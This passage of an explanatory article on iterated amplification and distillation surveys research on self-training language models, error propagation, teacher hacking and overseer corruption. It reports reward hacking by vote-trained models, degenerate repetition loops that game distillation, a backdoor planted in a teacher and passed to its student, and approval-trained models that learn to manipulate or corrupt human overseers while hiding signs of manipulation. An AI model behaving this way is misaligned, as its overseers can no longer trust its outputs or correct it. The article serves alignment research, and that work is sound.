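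The problems also got larger during training. Permutations started with 8 elements and grew by one step, up to a maximum of 64, whenever X predicted at least 85% of its labels correctly. Ordinary supervised learning needed this schedule too. H could answer with a question mark when X's replies contradicted each other. Those labels didn't count toward the 85%, because X could learn to predict question marks without learning the task.

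The shortest-path task breaks down less neatly than powers of a permutation, because H sometimes asks X the same question it has just received. When H is asked for the first point on the way from x to y, it asks X for one. It then gets another candidate, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of x. H checks that both are next to x and keeps the one that X reports as closer to y. So the question doesn't always get smaller, and the improvement comes from comparing candidates. Christiano worried about a similar search for the best design in his earlier writing on considered judgment, but here the right answer is a definite number, so a candidate can't be chosen for how impressive it seems.

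Christiano and colleagues acknowledged two simplifications. They replaced H with a program, so their experiments can't show whether people can split interesting questions or whether a model could learn to imitate them doing so. They also chose tasks with computable answers so that they could measure success, although the method is meant for tasks where nobody can measure it.

They also chose the questions so that X would practise everything H might ask it. If X trained only on thirteenth powers, it would never learn sixth powers, and H's subquestions would get useless replies. The program therefore drew powers from the ranges 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63 equally often. Nobody has a list of the subquestions people will ask when answering a question about transport policy, so the designer would have to build a suitable distribution of questions during training.

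### The difference from AlphaZero

The cycle closely resembles expert iteration, the method behind DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero. AlphaZero's neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search uses both to look many moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. The network then trains to predict the move the search chose, and the next search starts from the improved network. The search corresponds to Amplify(H, X) and the network to X.

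But AlphaZero is also trained on who won each game. If its search picks bad moves, it loses games, and the network's estimates change accordingly. Iterated amplification has no such external objective, so what counts as a good answer depends only on how H splits questions and combines the replies. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transport system. H might ask copies of X about costs, risks and the needs of different passengers, and then decide how much each of these matters. X is supposed to learn those value judgments along with the facts. If H weighs them badly, there is no external result, like a lost game, to reveal the mistake.

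### Language models that learn from their own combined answers

Since 2025, several groups have trained models on answers that no single copy of the model produced. Most of these methods replace H with a vote, a fixed instruction or a gradual increase in difficulty.

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) used tasks much like those of 2018 but did not split the questions. They trained a small model on 2 million correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits, written backwards. The model then answered 50,000 slightly longer sums, trained on its own answers, and repeated the process with numbers one digit longer. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. This works because a model that has learned to add 16-digit numbers can usually add 17-digit numbers too.

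Multiplication was harder. A model that started with correct products of numbers up to five digits long got only 13.7% of six-by-six-digit products right after seven rounds, because it was learning from its own mistakes. Lee and colleagues then trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. For five-by-six-digit products, the average model was right 31% of the time, but the answers they kept were right 93.3% of the time. After they also discarded suspiciously short answers, the models multiplied nine-digit numbers almost perfectly by round 31. They trained on the new answers without checking them against correct ones. The only outside help was the correct labels at the start and a known order of difficulty, which most real questions lack.

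*Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2025) is closer to Amplify(H, X), because a copy of the model reads the other copies' work before producing the target. The model in training writes eight answers to a question, and a frozen copy of the original model reads them and writes a single answer that reconciles them. For maths problems, each of the eight answers earns a reward if its result matches that of the merged answer. For health questions, the frozen copy turns the merged answer into a checklist of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reply recommends seeing a doctor, and OpenAI's GPT-4o marks the eight answers against this checklist.

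Merging produced better answers than one copy could. With Qwen 3 4B, merged answers scored 0.85 on a set of 500 maths problems, compared with 0.81 for a majority vote and 0.80 when the frozen copy saw only one attempt. On about 1% of problems, the merged answer was right even though all eight attempts were wrong. Training then raised scores by up to 33% on the maths problems and 30% on the health questions, relative to the original models. On health questions, training achieved the aim of distillation, since a single answer from the trained model was at least as good as a merged answer from the original and took about a ninth of the computation.

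The gains stopped once the eight answers became too similar for merging to add much. GPT-4o marked the health answers both during training and in the final test, where it used criteria written by doctors. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect what GPT-4o tends to mark highly. The maths rewards needed no outside judge, but the models were trained, without seeing the answers, on the same 500 problems later used to test them.

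Other groups have the copies debate before distillation. Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentArk*, trained a single model to reproduce the reasoning of several models in a debate. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that when debate and training alternated, the first round brought most of the gain. Two more rounds raised one model's majority-vote score on maths problems from 55.0 to 57.4, and another's score on school maths from 82.8 to 85.6. Amplification relies on many such rounds, so shrinking gains would limit how deep a tree the model could learn to imitate.

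### Training on a vote alone

Majority voting is the simplest of these schemes. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a maths model attempt each problem 32 times and rewarded every attempt that agreed with the most common answer. At its best, the model roughly doubled its score on competition problems it hadn't trained on. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained on correct answers.

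On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly rose. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. A model that always gives the same answer gets the full reward because its answers always agree. Such a model is also a fixed point of the vote, much like the "universal answer" that cousin_it feared in HCH. The 2018 scheme rules out this particular fixed point because H works out the easiest answers from correct facts, but nothing ties the vote to correct facts. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping at the peak, but finding it requires a small set of problems with correct answers.

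Voting also fails more often outside mathematics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) finds that voting succeeds only for models that specialise in maths. Qwen2.5-3B, a general model, improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps.

Voting works even though a vote can't correct an answer that most attempts get wrong. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain that each training step combines updates from many problems, so unrelated errors largely cancel. They tested this by reversing about 20% of correct rewards. The expected update still pointed in the right direction when they chose these rewards at random, but when they chose them by response length, its agreement with the correct direction fell to 0.29, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A flaw in how H combines replies would affect many questions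 in the same way, so a larger batch wouldn't cancel the resulting errors.

Even if each training step moves the model in nearly the correct direction, the final result can differ from that of training on correct answers. In the longer comparison by Wilson and colleagues, the majority answer of 64 attempts was right on 74.7% of test problems before training. Training on votes raised this to 77.2%, and training on correct answers raised it to 84.5%.

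### Where a checker comes in

DeepSeekMath-V2, a math model from DeepSeek, combines copies of a model with a signal from human experts. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first had mathematicians score a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers then trained a verifier model to predict the scores and list the errors in each proof. But the verifier could earn full reward by guessing the right score and inventing errors, so the mathematicians also rated its error reports. Another model learned from these ratings to check whether the reported errors were real.

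Copies of these models could then score new proofs. Many copies of the verifier examined each proof, and several others checked every report of an error. If majority votes confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If the copies found no real error, it got a 1. The remaining proofs were scored by experts or discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human scoring, and spot checks showed that its scores agreed well with those of experts. Using a large amount of search, the resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90.

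This is close to amplification applied to judging, since many copies together produce a label that one copy can't give reliably. But it still started from experts who could recognise a correct proof, while HCH was meant to help with questions where nobody can recognise a correct answer.

A perfect checker alone doesn't make the gains from this cycle accelerate. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a model trained on puzzles in a small programming language, and an exact interpreter checked every solution. The model improved each round, but the improvement didn't speed up. Given very many attempts at each puzzle, the original model solved more than the trained one. In this experiment, training mostly made the model quicker to find solutions it could already reach.

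*Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distills separately for each problem. The model briefly trains a small set of extra weights on eight attempts at the problem, then solves it afresh. When some attempts but fewer than half were right, the larger of the two models tested scored 10 points higher on average than the same model thinking at length on its own, but when all eight were wrong, it scored 4.5 points lower. The model had been trained to use the attempts, in one version on solutions by much stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in another with rewards for correct answers. In both versions, the training signal came from outside the group of copies.

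### Keeping the tree after training

The 2018 method uses the split only to make labels, and X then answers without it. Much recent work keeps the split when answering and trains the model to do it well. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards to teach a model when to hand subtasks to new copies of itself and how to communicate with them. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) trains only the top model of a recursive language model on short tasks, and that model learns to handle versions 2 to 64 times as long. On a larger scale, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to coordinate up to 100 helpers over 1,500 steps, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026).

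These systems can still run the whole tree when they answer, so the model doesn't have to compress everything into one step. But they usually learn from rewards for a checkable final result, such as code that passes its tests. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) points out that the subtasks a model invents rarely have checkable answers. Even when they do, solving them all correctly doesn't show that they were the right subtasks to create. In iterated amplification, H chooses the subtasks, and H's examples limit how well X can learn to choose them.

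## What an SGD update toward HCH needs

Each SGD update moves X's answers closer to those that H and several copies of X give together. Engineers hope that many such updates will also bring X closer to HCH. Whether this happens depends on properties of the training signal that the loss doesn't measure.

### What the loss measures

In imitative amplification, X learns to reproduce the answers of Amplify(H, X). A program draws a question Q from the training distribution D. H then answers it with the help of X̄, a copy of X whose weights stay fixed during the update. The loss is

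L(w) = E[−log p(A | Q; w)], where Q ∼ D and A ∼ Amplify(H, X̄)(Q)

A is the sampled answer, p(A | Q; w) is the probability that X assigns to it with weights w, and E is the average over questions and answers.

X̄ has to stay fixed because H's answer depends on X̄'s replies. If SGD could adjust those replies, it could lower the loss by making H more predictable, for example by making the replies so useless that H always gives up. With X̄ fixed, SGD can lower the loss only by improving the model's predictions of the sampled answers.

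Suppose Amplify(H, X̄) answers a certain yes-or-no question with "yes" 90% of the time. If X gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, the average loss is 0.69. At 0.9 the loss reaches its minimum of 0.33, and at 0.99 it rises to 0.47 because X is overconfident. In general, the loss has two parts:

L(w) = entropy of the amplified system's answers + KL divergence between its answers and X's

Entropy measures how unpredictable the answers are. It accounts for the 0.33 in the example, and changing w can't reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if X assigns the same probabilities as the amplified system, and positive otherwise. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about ordinary distillation, where the log-loss equals this divergence up to a constant.

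Neither part includes HCH. Even if HCH would answer "no", X gets the lowest loss by saying "yes" 90% of the time. Both parts also change whenever engineers update X̄, so a falling loss may mean that X has improved, or only that the answers have become easier to predict.

A model can even reach the lowest possible loss and still be wrong. In the earlier example of the eight seats, X's wrong reply that six moves lead from seat 1 to seat 3 made H answer "5" instead of "7". If X trains only on questions about 13 moves, nothing corrects that reply, and X can learn to answer "5" with certainty and zero loss. Training X on questions about three and six moves as well would fix this.

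More questions don't help if H's method is wrong. Suppose H always forgets the extra single move that odd numbers require. H then makes 2 moves instead of 3, 4 instead of 6, and 8 instead of 13, which leads back to seat 1. These answers are consistent with each other, and X can learn them all with zero loss. Circular questions allow still more wrong solutions, because H can repeat X's answer and X can then learn it from H.

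### Random and systematic errors

Some errors in the labels do little harm. Suppose the amplified system names the right seat 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other seven at random. After enough training, X gives the right seat a probability of 0.8 and each of the others about 0.03. If X outputs its most probable answer, it is always right and so outperforms the amplified system. If X samples from its probabilities instead, it is wrong 20% of the time, like the amplified system.

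Suppose the amplified system names the same wrong seat 80% of the time. X learns to give that answer, and more data reinforces the error. As with training on majority votes, training largely averages out unrelated errors on different questions, but not errors caused by a flaw in H's method.

Ordinary tests can also miss a copied error. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a teacher model a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. They included the trigger in some of the training prompts. The student learned the harmful behaviour but also refused ordinary harmful requests more often than before, so a safety test without the trigger would have shown an improvement. Because the researchers planted the backdoor, their result doesn't show that such errors arise on their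 own.

Engineers can limit the damage from a teacher's errors if they know where it fails. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) first trains a student on problems that its teacher solved, then uses the resulting changes in the student's predictions to weight each attempt at the other problems. This raised scores in maths and programming by up to 2.7 percentage points. But the method requires knowing which problems the teacher solved, and nobody knows that for the questions HCH is meant for.

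A low loss is therefore only useful evidence about X if several other things are true:

- Amplify(H, X) answers better than X does alone. Otherwise X learns nothing from it, or gets worse.
- The training questions include the subquestions that H will ask, and the subquestions of those.
- X̄ changes slowly enough for X to catch up with it.
- People supply enough examples for H′, the model that imitates H, to behave like H even on rare questions where a mistake matters.
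- X can't make itself look better by influencing how H judges it.

### How errors pass from one round to the next

A better teacher can still pass on more errors in every round. The following model is a deliberately simple illustration. Let eₙ be the share of X's answers that are wrong after round n. H makes a mistake of its own with probability h, and X fails to learn a label correctly with probability d. H asks k subquestions, and each wrong reply spoils the final answer with probability s. Then, approximately,

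eₙ₊₁ = h + d + k·s·eₙ

Let h + d = 0.02 and k = 3. In the first round, H answers without X, so the error is 2%. In later rounds, the error depends on s.

| Round | Error if s = 0.2 | Error if s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 4.6% | 14.9% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 51.9% |
| 14 | 5.0% | 118% |

With s = 0.2, k·s is 0.6, so 60% of each round's error rate carries over to the next. The error rate settles where e = 0.02 + 0.6e, which gives e = 0.05. With s = 0.4, k·s is 1.2, so the error rate keeps growing.

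The formula can give an impossible error rate like 118% because it adds probabilities, which is accurate only while they are small. If mistakes are independent and we combine their probabilities exactly, the error settles at about 4.8% in the first case and 49% in the second. The earlier calculation for powers of a permutation corresponds to k = 2, s = 1 and h + d = 0.01, so the error slightly more than doubled at each level.

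*Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, raises the worry that imitation loses small details, which might be tolerable once but not 100 times in a row. In this model, if s = 0.2, 100 rounds do no more harm than 15, because H works out every label afresh. If s = 0.4, even ten rounds are too many. According to the FAQ, most of the assurance that X is safe should come from rewards and from questioning X about its reasoning, rather than from imitation.

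The illustration simplifies by using one error rate for all questions, while a real model may be reliable on arithmetic and usually wrong on history. It also keeps h constant, although H may make more mistakes as X's replies become harder to understand, and it counts every error as equally bad.

### Cross-checks and votes

H can lower s by checking replies against each other. Suppose X again replies that six moves from seat 1 lead to seat 3. H also asks where three moves from seat 1 lead, and X replies "8". H then asks where three moves from seat 8 lead, and X replies "5". Seats 3 and 5 can't both be right, so H can ask again or decline to answer.

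But each check is another question that X can get wrong. If H asks six questions instead of three and s falls only from 0.4 to 0.2, k·s is still 1.2 and nothing has improved. Checks help most when a wrong reply to one only makes H look again, as it would here.

Another approach is to ask several copies the same question. The FAQ calls this reliability amplification, which it describes as combining agents that are right, say, 80% of the time into a group that is right with arbitrarily high probability. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of three such agents is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of 11 is right 98.8% of the time. In the error model, the probability that at least two of three independent copies are wrong is about 3e². If H takes a majority vote on each subquestion, the error with s = 0.4 settles at about 2.2% instead of growing, provided it starts low.

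Independence is a strong assumption for copies of one model. If every copy gets the same 20% of questions wrong, the vote is still right only 80% of the time. Even with independent errors, if each copy has a 30% chance of getting a question right, a majority of three is right less than 22% of the time. The FAQ lists a separate problem, security amplification, which means reducing the set of inputs that make the whole group go badly wrong.

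Many questions also have more than one good answer, so the copies may disagree even if none has made a mistake. In Christiano's version of reliability amplification, three copies discuss the question and each propose an action. They then vote for every proposal they approve of, and a program picks at random among those with the most votes. If one copy is faulty, the other two have to recognise each other's proposals as good. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random. If the copies can't tell which answer is bad, voting can't reduce the error rate below 1%.

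The three copies also need similar abilities, since a faulty copy that is much more capable than the other two could persuade them to accept its answer. In a longer task, they have to write down a shared plan, or the first vote commits the group to an idea that only one of them understands. All this leaves less time for the question itself. Reliability amplification therefore makes the group more reliable but less capable, while splitting questions makes it more capable but less reliable. The method needs to combine the two in a way that improves both reliability and capability, and nobody has shown that this is possible for open-ended questions.

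### Moving toward the teacher and away from the truth

X can get closer to the amplified system while moving away from what that system is supposed to approximate. Tiapkin and colleagues call this teacher hacking. It is hard to observe in practice because nobody has the ideal answers, so they set up an experiment where a third model supplied those answers.

The "oracle" was Flan-T5-XL, a language model with 3 billion weights, whose outputs counted as the truth by definition. In the main experiment, on summarising news articles, a teacher with 800 million weights and a student with 250 million first learned from 25,000 of the oracle's summaries. The student then learned from the teacher's summaries of 200,000 articles, going through this fixed set 50 times. On articles outside the training set, the student kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle shrank at first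 and then grew.

The student matched the teacher better on new examples too, so a test against the teacher would have shown steady progress. Ordinary overfitting is different because the model does well only on its training examples. In iterated amplification, Amplify(H, X) is the teacher and HCH takes the place of the oracle, but nobody can measure X's distance from HCH.

Tiapkin and colleagues found that teacher hacking didn't occur when the teacher or the student wrote new responses for each batch, or when training went through the fixed set only one to three times. With the total number of summaries held constant, using fewer articles with more summaries each led to almost the same training loss and distance from the teacher, but a greater distance from the oracle. They also found a warning sign that doesn't require an oracle. The distance from the teacher fell along a straight line on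 a log-log plot when the data was new, but left this line with the fixed set when teacher hacking began.

The method of Christiano and colleagues (2018) does fairly well here, because it kept producing new questions and answers and discarded each pair after about ten uses. Fresh data keeps X from drifting further from the truth than it needs to, but it doesn't correct the teacher's own mistakes.

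### Replies that influence the teacher

A student can also change its teacher's output. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next word at each point, which depend on what the student has written so far. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that students trained this way increasingly repeated phrases in loops. One repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times in its answers to maths problems. The share of responses with such loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% afterwards.

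The loops scored well because each repetition made the next one more predictable for both the teacher and the student. After 16 repetitions, the KL divergence between the two was 63 times smaller. When given a text that already contained a loop, the teacher continued the loop in 93% of cases. The student's predictions therefore matched the teacher's almost perfectly even though the student was writing nonsense.

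Agreement was also a poor guide to where the student could learn. When Yu and colleagues trained a student only on the 60% of positions where it already matched the teacher best, its maths score rose from 6.87% to 7.18%. Training on the 20% with the largest mismatch raised it to 14.58%. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026) similarly reports that the method with the highest success rate in training (54%) ended with the lowest student-teacher agreement (57%). That method also used three times as much text from the teacher, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

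The loss for imitative amplification avoids this problem because X has to predict answers that the amplified system wrote, not text that X wrote itself. But H reads the replies of X̄ before answering, and *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* argues that this gives the copies great power over H. In a large project, H can't read everything and has to rely on the copies' summaries and forecasts, which can mislead H even if every statement in them is true. If the copies all lean the same way, even without conspiring, H will too, and X will then learn the biased conclusion as H's own.

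The same essay describes how such a slant could grow. Suppose H asks several copies for a plan and stops at the first one H likes. That plan becomes the recorded answer, and X learns to produce plans that win H's approval quickly. After a few rounds, X might be very good at persuading H. If H looks for signs of manipulation, the process also favours plans that show no such signs, even if they are manipulative. The essay includes no experiment to support this, and the effect would be weaker if H compared all the plans and checked their claims separately instead of taking the first attractive one.

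### Small updates with large effects

Even with a perfect teacher, the random choice of examples in each batch adds noise to the weights. Block, Zhang and colleagues studied what this noise does when a model's outputs affect its later inputs in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2024). They trained networks to imitate an expert program that controlled a simulated walking robot for up to 1,000 steps. The imitation loss fell smoothly, but the distance and stability of the walk, which determined the reward, fluctuated sharply, sometimes from one update to the next.

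When a robot imitating an expert makes a slightly wrong movement, it ends up in a slightly unfamiliar position, where its next movement is likely to be worse. Eventually it may fall over. Block and colleagues constructed an example in which an imitator deviates from the expert by a small amount δ over T steps. The imitation loss is at most proportional to T·δ², but the lost reward can grow exponentially with T·δ.

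More data didn't solve the problem, since the swings continued even when every update used new examples. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced them but slowed training. The best remedy was to keep a running average of the weights:

w̄ ← (1 − γ)·w̄ + γ·w

Here γ is small, so w̄ follows w with a delay and most of the noise cancels. Averaging greatly reduced the swings, and it did not hurt performance in any of the robot experiments.

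Block and colleagues saw something similar in a small language model that wrote children's stories. After every update, they had it continue the same story openings. In one, a boy called Tim and his dog Spot find a big ball. In the continuations after updates 15,027 to 15,035, the two fought over it. After the next two updates they shared it, and from update 15,040 they were fighting again, though the loss had barely changed.

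Iterated amplification also contains a loop of this kind. X̄'s replies affect which question H asks next, and H's answers become the labels for the following round. If X̄ were the latest version of X, a chance fluctuation could change many labels at once, so there is good reason to use averaged weights for X̄, as the 2018 experiment did. But the tree in that experiment was only a few levels deep, so we can't infer the size of the effect from the robots' exponential losses. Averaging also doesn't correct errors that every version of X makes, because it only removes noise.

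### How many human answers it takes

People also have to supply enough answers. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that a student can need far fewer samples if its teacher provides the probabilities of all possible next steps instead of only the step it chose. H′ can supply these probabilities, but a person usually gives one answer, and nobody can read off the probabilities of the answers they didn't give.

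The number of samples could become enormous if some models are dishonest. In the exchange with Christiano that MIRI published, Yudkowsky considered a scheme as he understood it from Christiano. Engineers train a million predictors of human behaviour, in the hope that at least one aims only to predict faithfully. They compare the predictors, ask real people where the predictions differ, and discard the predictors that were wrong. A clever dishonest predictor would behave well almost all the time.

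Yudkowsky imagined a tree of people who send about a quadrillion messages, of which a billion give an opportunity to corrupt the result. A dishonest predictor replaces each of these with a harmful message with a probability of only one in a million. Over a billion messages, that still produces about a thousand harmful ones. To do this, the predictor has to take a millionth of the probability away from the messages that people really write. Each real answer therefore lowers its odds relative to an honest predictor by a factor of 0.999999. After a million answers, the odds have fallen only to

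0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

of what they were. Odds of 1,000 to 1 against the dishonest predictor take about 7 million answers. With a million predictors, some can gain a thousandfold advantage by making lucky guesses, so Yudkowsky doubled the figure to 14 million. Each answer takes a person one day, which makes about 38,000 person-years. He suspected, without being sure, that every bad predictor might require another 14 million.

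He also doubted that anyone could carry out the comparison. The exact wording of a person's message is always very improbable, and a predictor can't list the probabilities of all possible messages.

Christiano replied that, under plausible assumptions, a constant number of samples per bad predictor would probably suffice. He called this a tricky mathematical problem, but not a frightening one compared with the others. The exchange contains no proof. One reason for hope is that engineers can choose their questions instead of picking them at random. If a predictor gives a definite wrong answer to some question, asking a person that question exposes it immediately. Yudkowsky's estimate concerns tiny shifts in probability, which are harder to catch.

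*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) offers a more careful way to decide when to ask the person. The imitator keeps a set of the models that best explain the person's past behaviour, and gives each possible answer the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. For example, if one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator says "yes" with probability 0.6, says "no" with probability 0.1, and asks the person with the remaining probability of 0.3. If a correct model of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives any answer with a higher probability than the person would. A dishonest model in the set can then cause extra questions, but it can't make a harmful answer more likely.

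The paper proves that the correct model stays in the set with high probability, and that the imitator asks questions less and less often. But the bound on the number of questions worsens with the cube of a parameter that controls how many models the imitator keeps, and caution requires keeping many. The proof also assumes that a correct model of the person is among the candidates from the start. In amplification, the imitator would have to learn the behaviour of a person with helpers, and the bound would grow with every round. Running many models for each answer also takes a lot of compute, whereas SGD normally yields a single network.

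In the end, neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano put much hope in large collections of predictors. Christiano thought that even a million might not include an honest one, and agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be unacceptable. He had become more optimistic about inspecting models and verifying their behaviour. He also agreed that nobody could rely on perfect imitation. He aimed to train imitators that might make many mistakes but would never work toward a harmful goal. Yudkowsky doubted that a model capable of imitating people so closely would be weak enough to trust.

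## Copying the amplified system's answers or seeking its approval

X may be unable to perfectly imitate a person with helpers, but engineers can also use the amplified system to judge X's answers. In approval-based amplification, X writes an answer, H and several copies of X rate it, and X learns to get high ratings. This method needs the same people and models as imitative amplification, but it rewards different answers and fails in different ways.

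### One question under both signals

Suppose the question is how a town should reduce accidents at a dangerous junction. In imitative amplification, the human H asks copies of the model X about accident records and costs, then writes a recommendation for X to copy. In approval-based amplification, H reads X's recommendation, asks the copies whether its figures are right, and gives it a mark out of ten.

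| Recommendation | How often Amplify(H, X) writes it | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Build a roundabout | 60% | 7 |
| Install traffic lights | 30% | 6 |
| Lower the speed limit | 10% | 4 |
| Narrow the lanes and raise the crossings | 0% | 9 |

X does best under imitation by giving the first three recommendations with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Under approval, it does best by always giving the fourth, even though H would never have thought of it.

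The two updates look similar:

Imitation: Δw = η ∇log p(A | Q; w), where Amplify(H, X̄) wrote A

Approval: Δw = η (r − b) ∇log p(A | Q; w), where X wrote A

Here r is the mark and b is the average mark of X's answers. If X already matches the amplified system, b is 6.4. An answer that recommends a roundabout scores 0.6 above average, so the update makes it slightly more likely. If X ever recommends narrower lanes, that answer scores 2.6 above average, so its update is weighted over four times as heavily.

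This update depends on the mark but not on the reason for it. Narrower lanes may be the best plan, or X may have supported them with impressive statistics that H didn't check. Hubinger expects approval to produce more capable models than imitation if people recognise good ideas more easily than they think of them. But he expects some ideas to be convincing but bad. If their flaws take years to appear, approval will seem to work better than it does until then.

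### What a perfect score would produce

In 2020, Hubinger compared the two signals by considering how a model with the lowest possible loss would behave under each. Let l* be the lowest loss that any function from questions to answers can reach. He calls a loss function L outer aligned at optimum if every model M with L(M) = l* is at least trying to do what we want. Such a model can still make honest mistakes, as even HCH does.

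No real model will reach l*, but Hubinger cares about it because a loss that works well for weak models may stop working as models get better at minimising it. He thinks this is much less likely if even a perfect minimiser would be safe.

The optimum of imitative amplification is HCH, which consists entirely of people. Engineers can choose these people and instruct them, for example, not to run arbitrary programs. Hubinger thinks this is a strong reason to believe that HCH would at least be trying to help.

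Approval-based amplification generally leads to a tree more like Christiano's max-HCH, in which every person gets advice from a model that maximises approval. Showing that this tree is safe requires knowing what the most approved texts look like, and Hubinger finds it very likely that some of them would manipulate their readers into approving them.

Hubinger mentions one way to get HCH back, in which H writes an answer first, then sees X's answer and marks how close the two are. He doubts that this works in practice, because reading X's answer could change how H thinks about the marking.

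One commenter objected that a model could hack its operating system and then give the same answers as before. If the loss depends only on answers, this model is also optimal, so no such loss meets the definition. Hubinger replied that he counts every channel through which a model affects the world as part of its output. Another commenter noted that HCH becomes trivially safe if everyone in it refuses all questions except simple arithmetic. Hubinger accepted this and restated his claim, saying he thinks an HCH of real people with careful instructions is more likely to be too weak than to be unsafe.

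The researcher William Saunders raised a more practical problem. People in HCH might be unable to answer hard questions without searching through many possible texts for the one they like best. If they search this way, imitating them brings back the dangers of maximising approval. Saunders thought imitation was probably safer for problems that people can solve without such a search, and he wanted to use imitation as much as possible.

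### Why Christiano and Ought moved toward approval

Wei Dai thought Hubinger's argument left readers wondering why Christiano and Ought had moved away from imitation, and he summarised their reasons from an email conversation with Hubinger, Christiano and Saunders. Saunders, and presumably Christiano, believed that approval could be outer aligned too, though Saunders had not yet given the others a full argument. Saunders also found approval easier to test with people. Christiano's main worry was that the amplified system would eventually become too capable for X to imitate, and X's closest imitation may then be a poor answer.

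Christiano's *Against mimicry* illustrates this with a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over exactly as the person does. If it always fails, it matches the person 5% of the time, whereas if it always stacks slowly, it never matches the person. By this measure, and by several others including KL divergence, the best imitation is to fail every time.

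The person could demonstrate slow stacking by controlling the robot remotely, which would solve the problem if the robot's body were the only obstacle. But Christiano later explained that he was mostly thinking of models that imitate an amplified system. Each round of amplification makes the teacher more capable, but the model's number of weights stays fixed.

For example, suppose the amplified system writes a mathematical proof of 500 tokens. About 450 of them are routine, as in "without loss of generality" or "it follows that". The other 50 contain the reasoning, and X can only guess each of these from 100 possibilities. If X learns only the style of the proof, and so gives each routine token a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, its loss falls from 542 to 278, but its chance of getting all 50 reasoning tokens right is still 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

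X might be able to give a more useful answer, such as that it can't prove the theorem but has confirmed the first thousand cases. Training X to imitate the amplified system doesn't reward this answer, because the amplified system never gives it. An overseer who rates answers can prefer it to a fake proof, if they notice that the proof is fake.

Dai suggested that the overseer instead simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child. It could gradually make the material harder, and go back or try another explanation when X stops learning. He got no reply. Someone else proposed a loss that counts similar behaviour as nearly right, so that the robot would get credit for stacking blocks slowly. This may work for blocks, but nobody has a good measure of how close one written argument is to another.

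Christiano also considered compromises, such as training X on approval but penalising it for moving too far from an attempted imitation. He called these "tricky but maybe helpful". He was more concerned that engineers have to fix the overseer's weaknesses anyway, because searching for the highest-rated action is too useful to give up.

### Inputs that corrupt the overseer

Some texts might not only mislead H about one answer but also turn H against the system. Saunders describes this fear in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, with examples such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat. A person corrupted this way could then send the same text to others. The ten-level tree contains about 1.1 billion people, so if each has a one-in-a-billion chance of becoming corrupted, the chance that at least one does is about 67%.

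Approval training increases this danger because each update reinforces whatever raised the score, including text that exploits a weakness in H. If X imitated the amplified system perfectly, it would write such text only as often as that system does.

Saunders distinguishes two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer can read any text and has between 15 minutes and a day to deal with it. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only inputs from a fixed, finite set. This limit also applies to replies from other copies, although the overseer can pass information along without reading it. Because the set is fixed and finite, engineers can try to check that nothing in it corrupts the overseer.

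Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10⁸ inputs cover every two-word phrase, and 10³⁰ cover every phrase of about seven words. If a person needs a minute for each input, 10⁸ inputs take about 800 working years, which is expensive but possible. Nobody could get through 10³⁰. Saunders points out that once every input has been checked, a table of the person's responses could replace the person. So a low-bandwidth overseer can do only the tasks that a tree of such tables can do.

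The drawback is that people lose much of what makes them useful. A translator who sees two words at a time can't judge the tone of a sentence. People also can't write down all the knowledge they use when they see a whole task. They would have to work out explicit procedures for everything, and Saunders says "AI learning to reason from humans" no longer accurately describes this.

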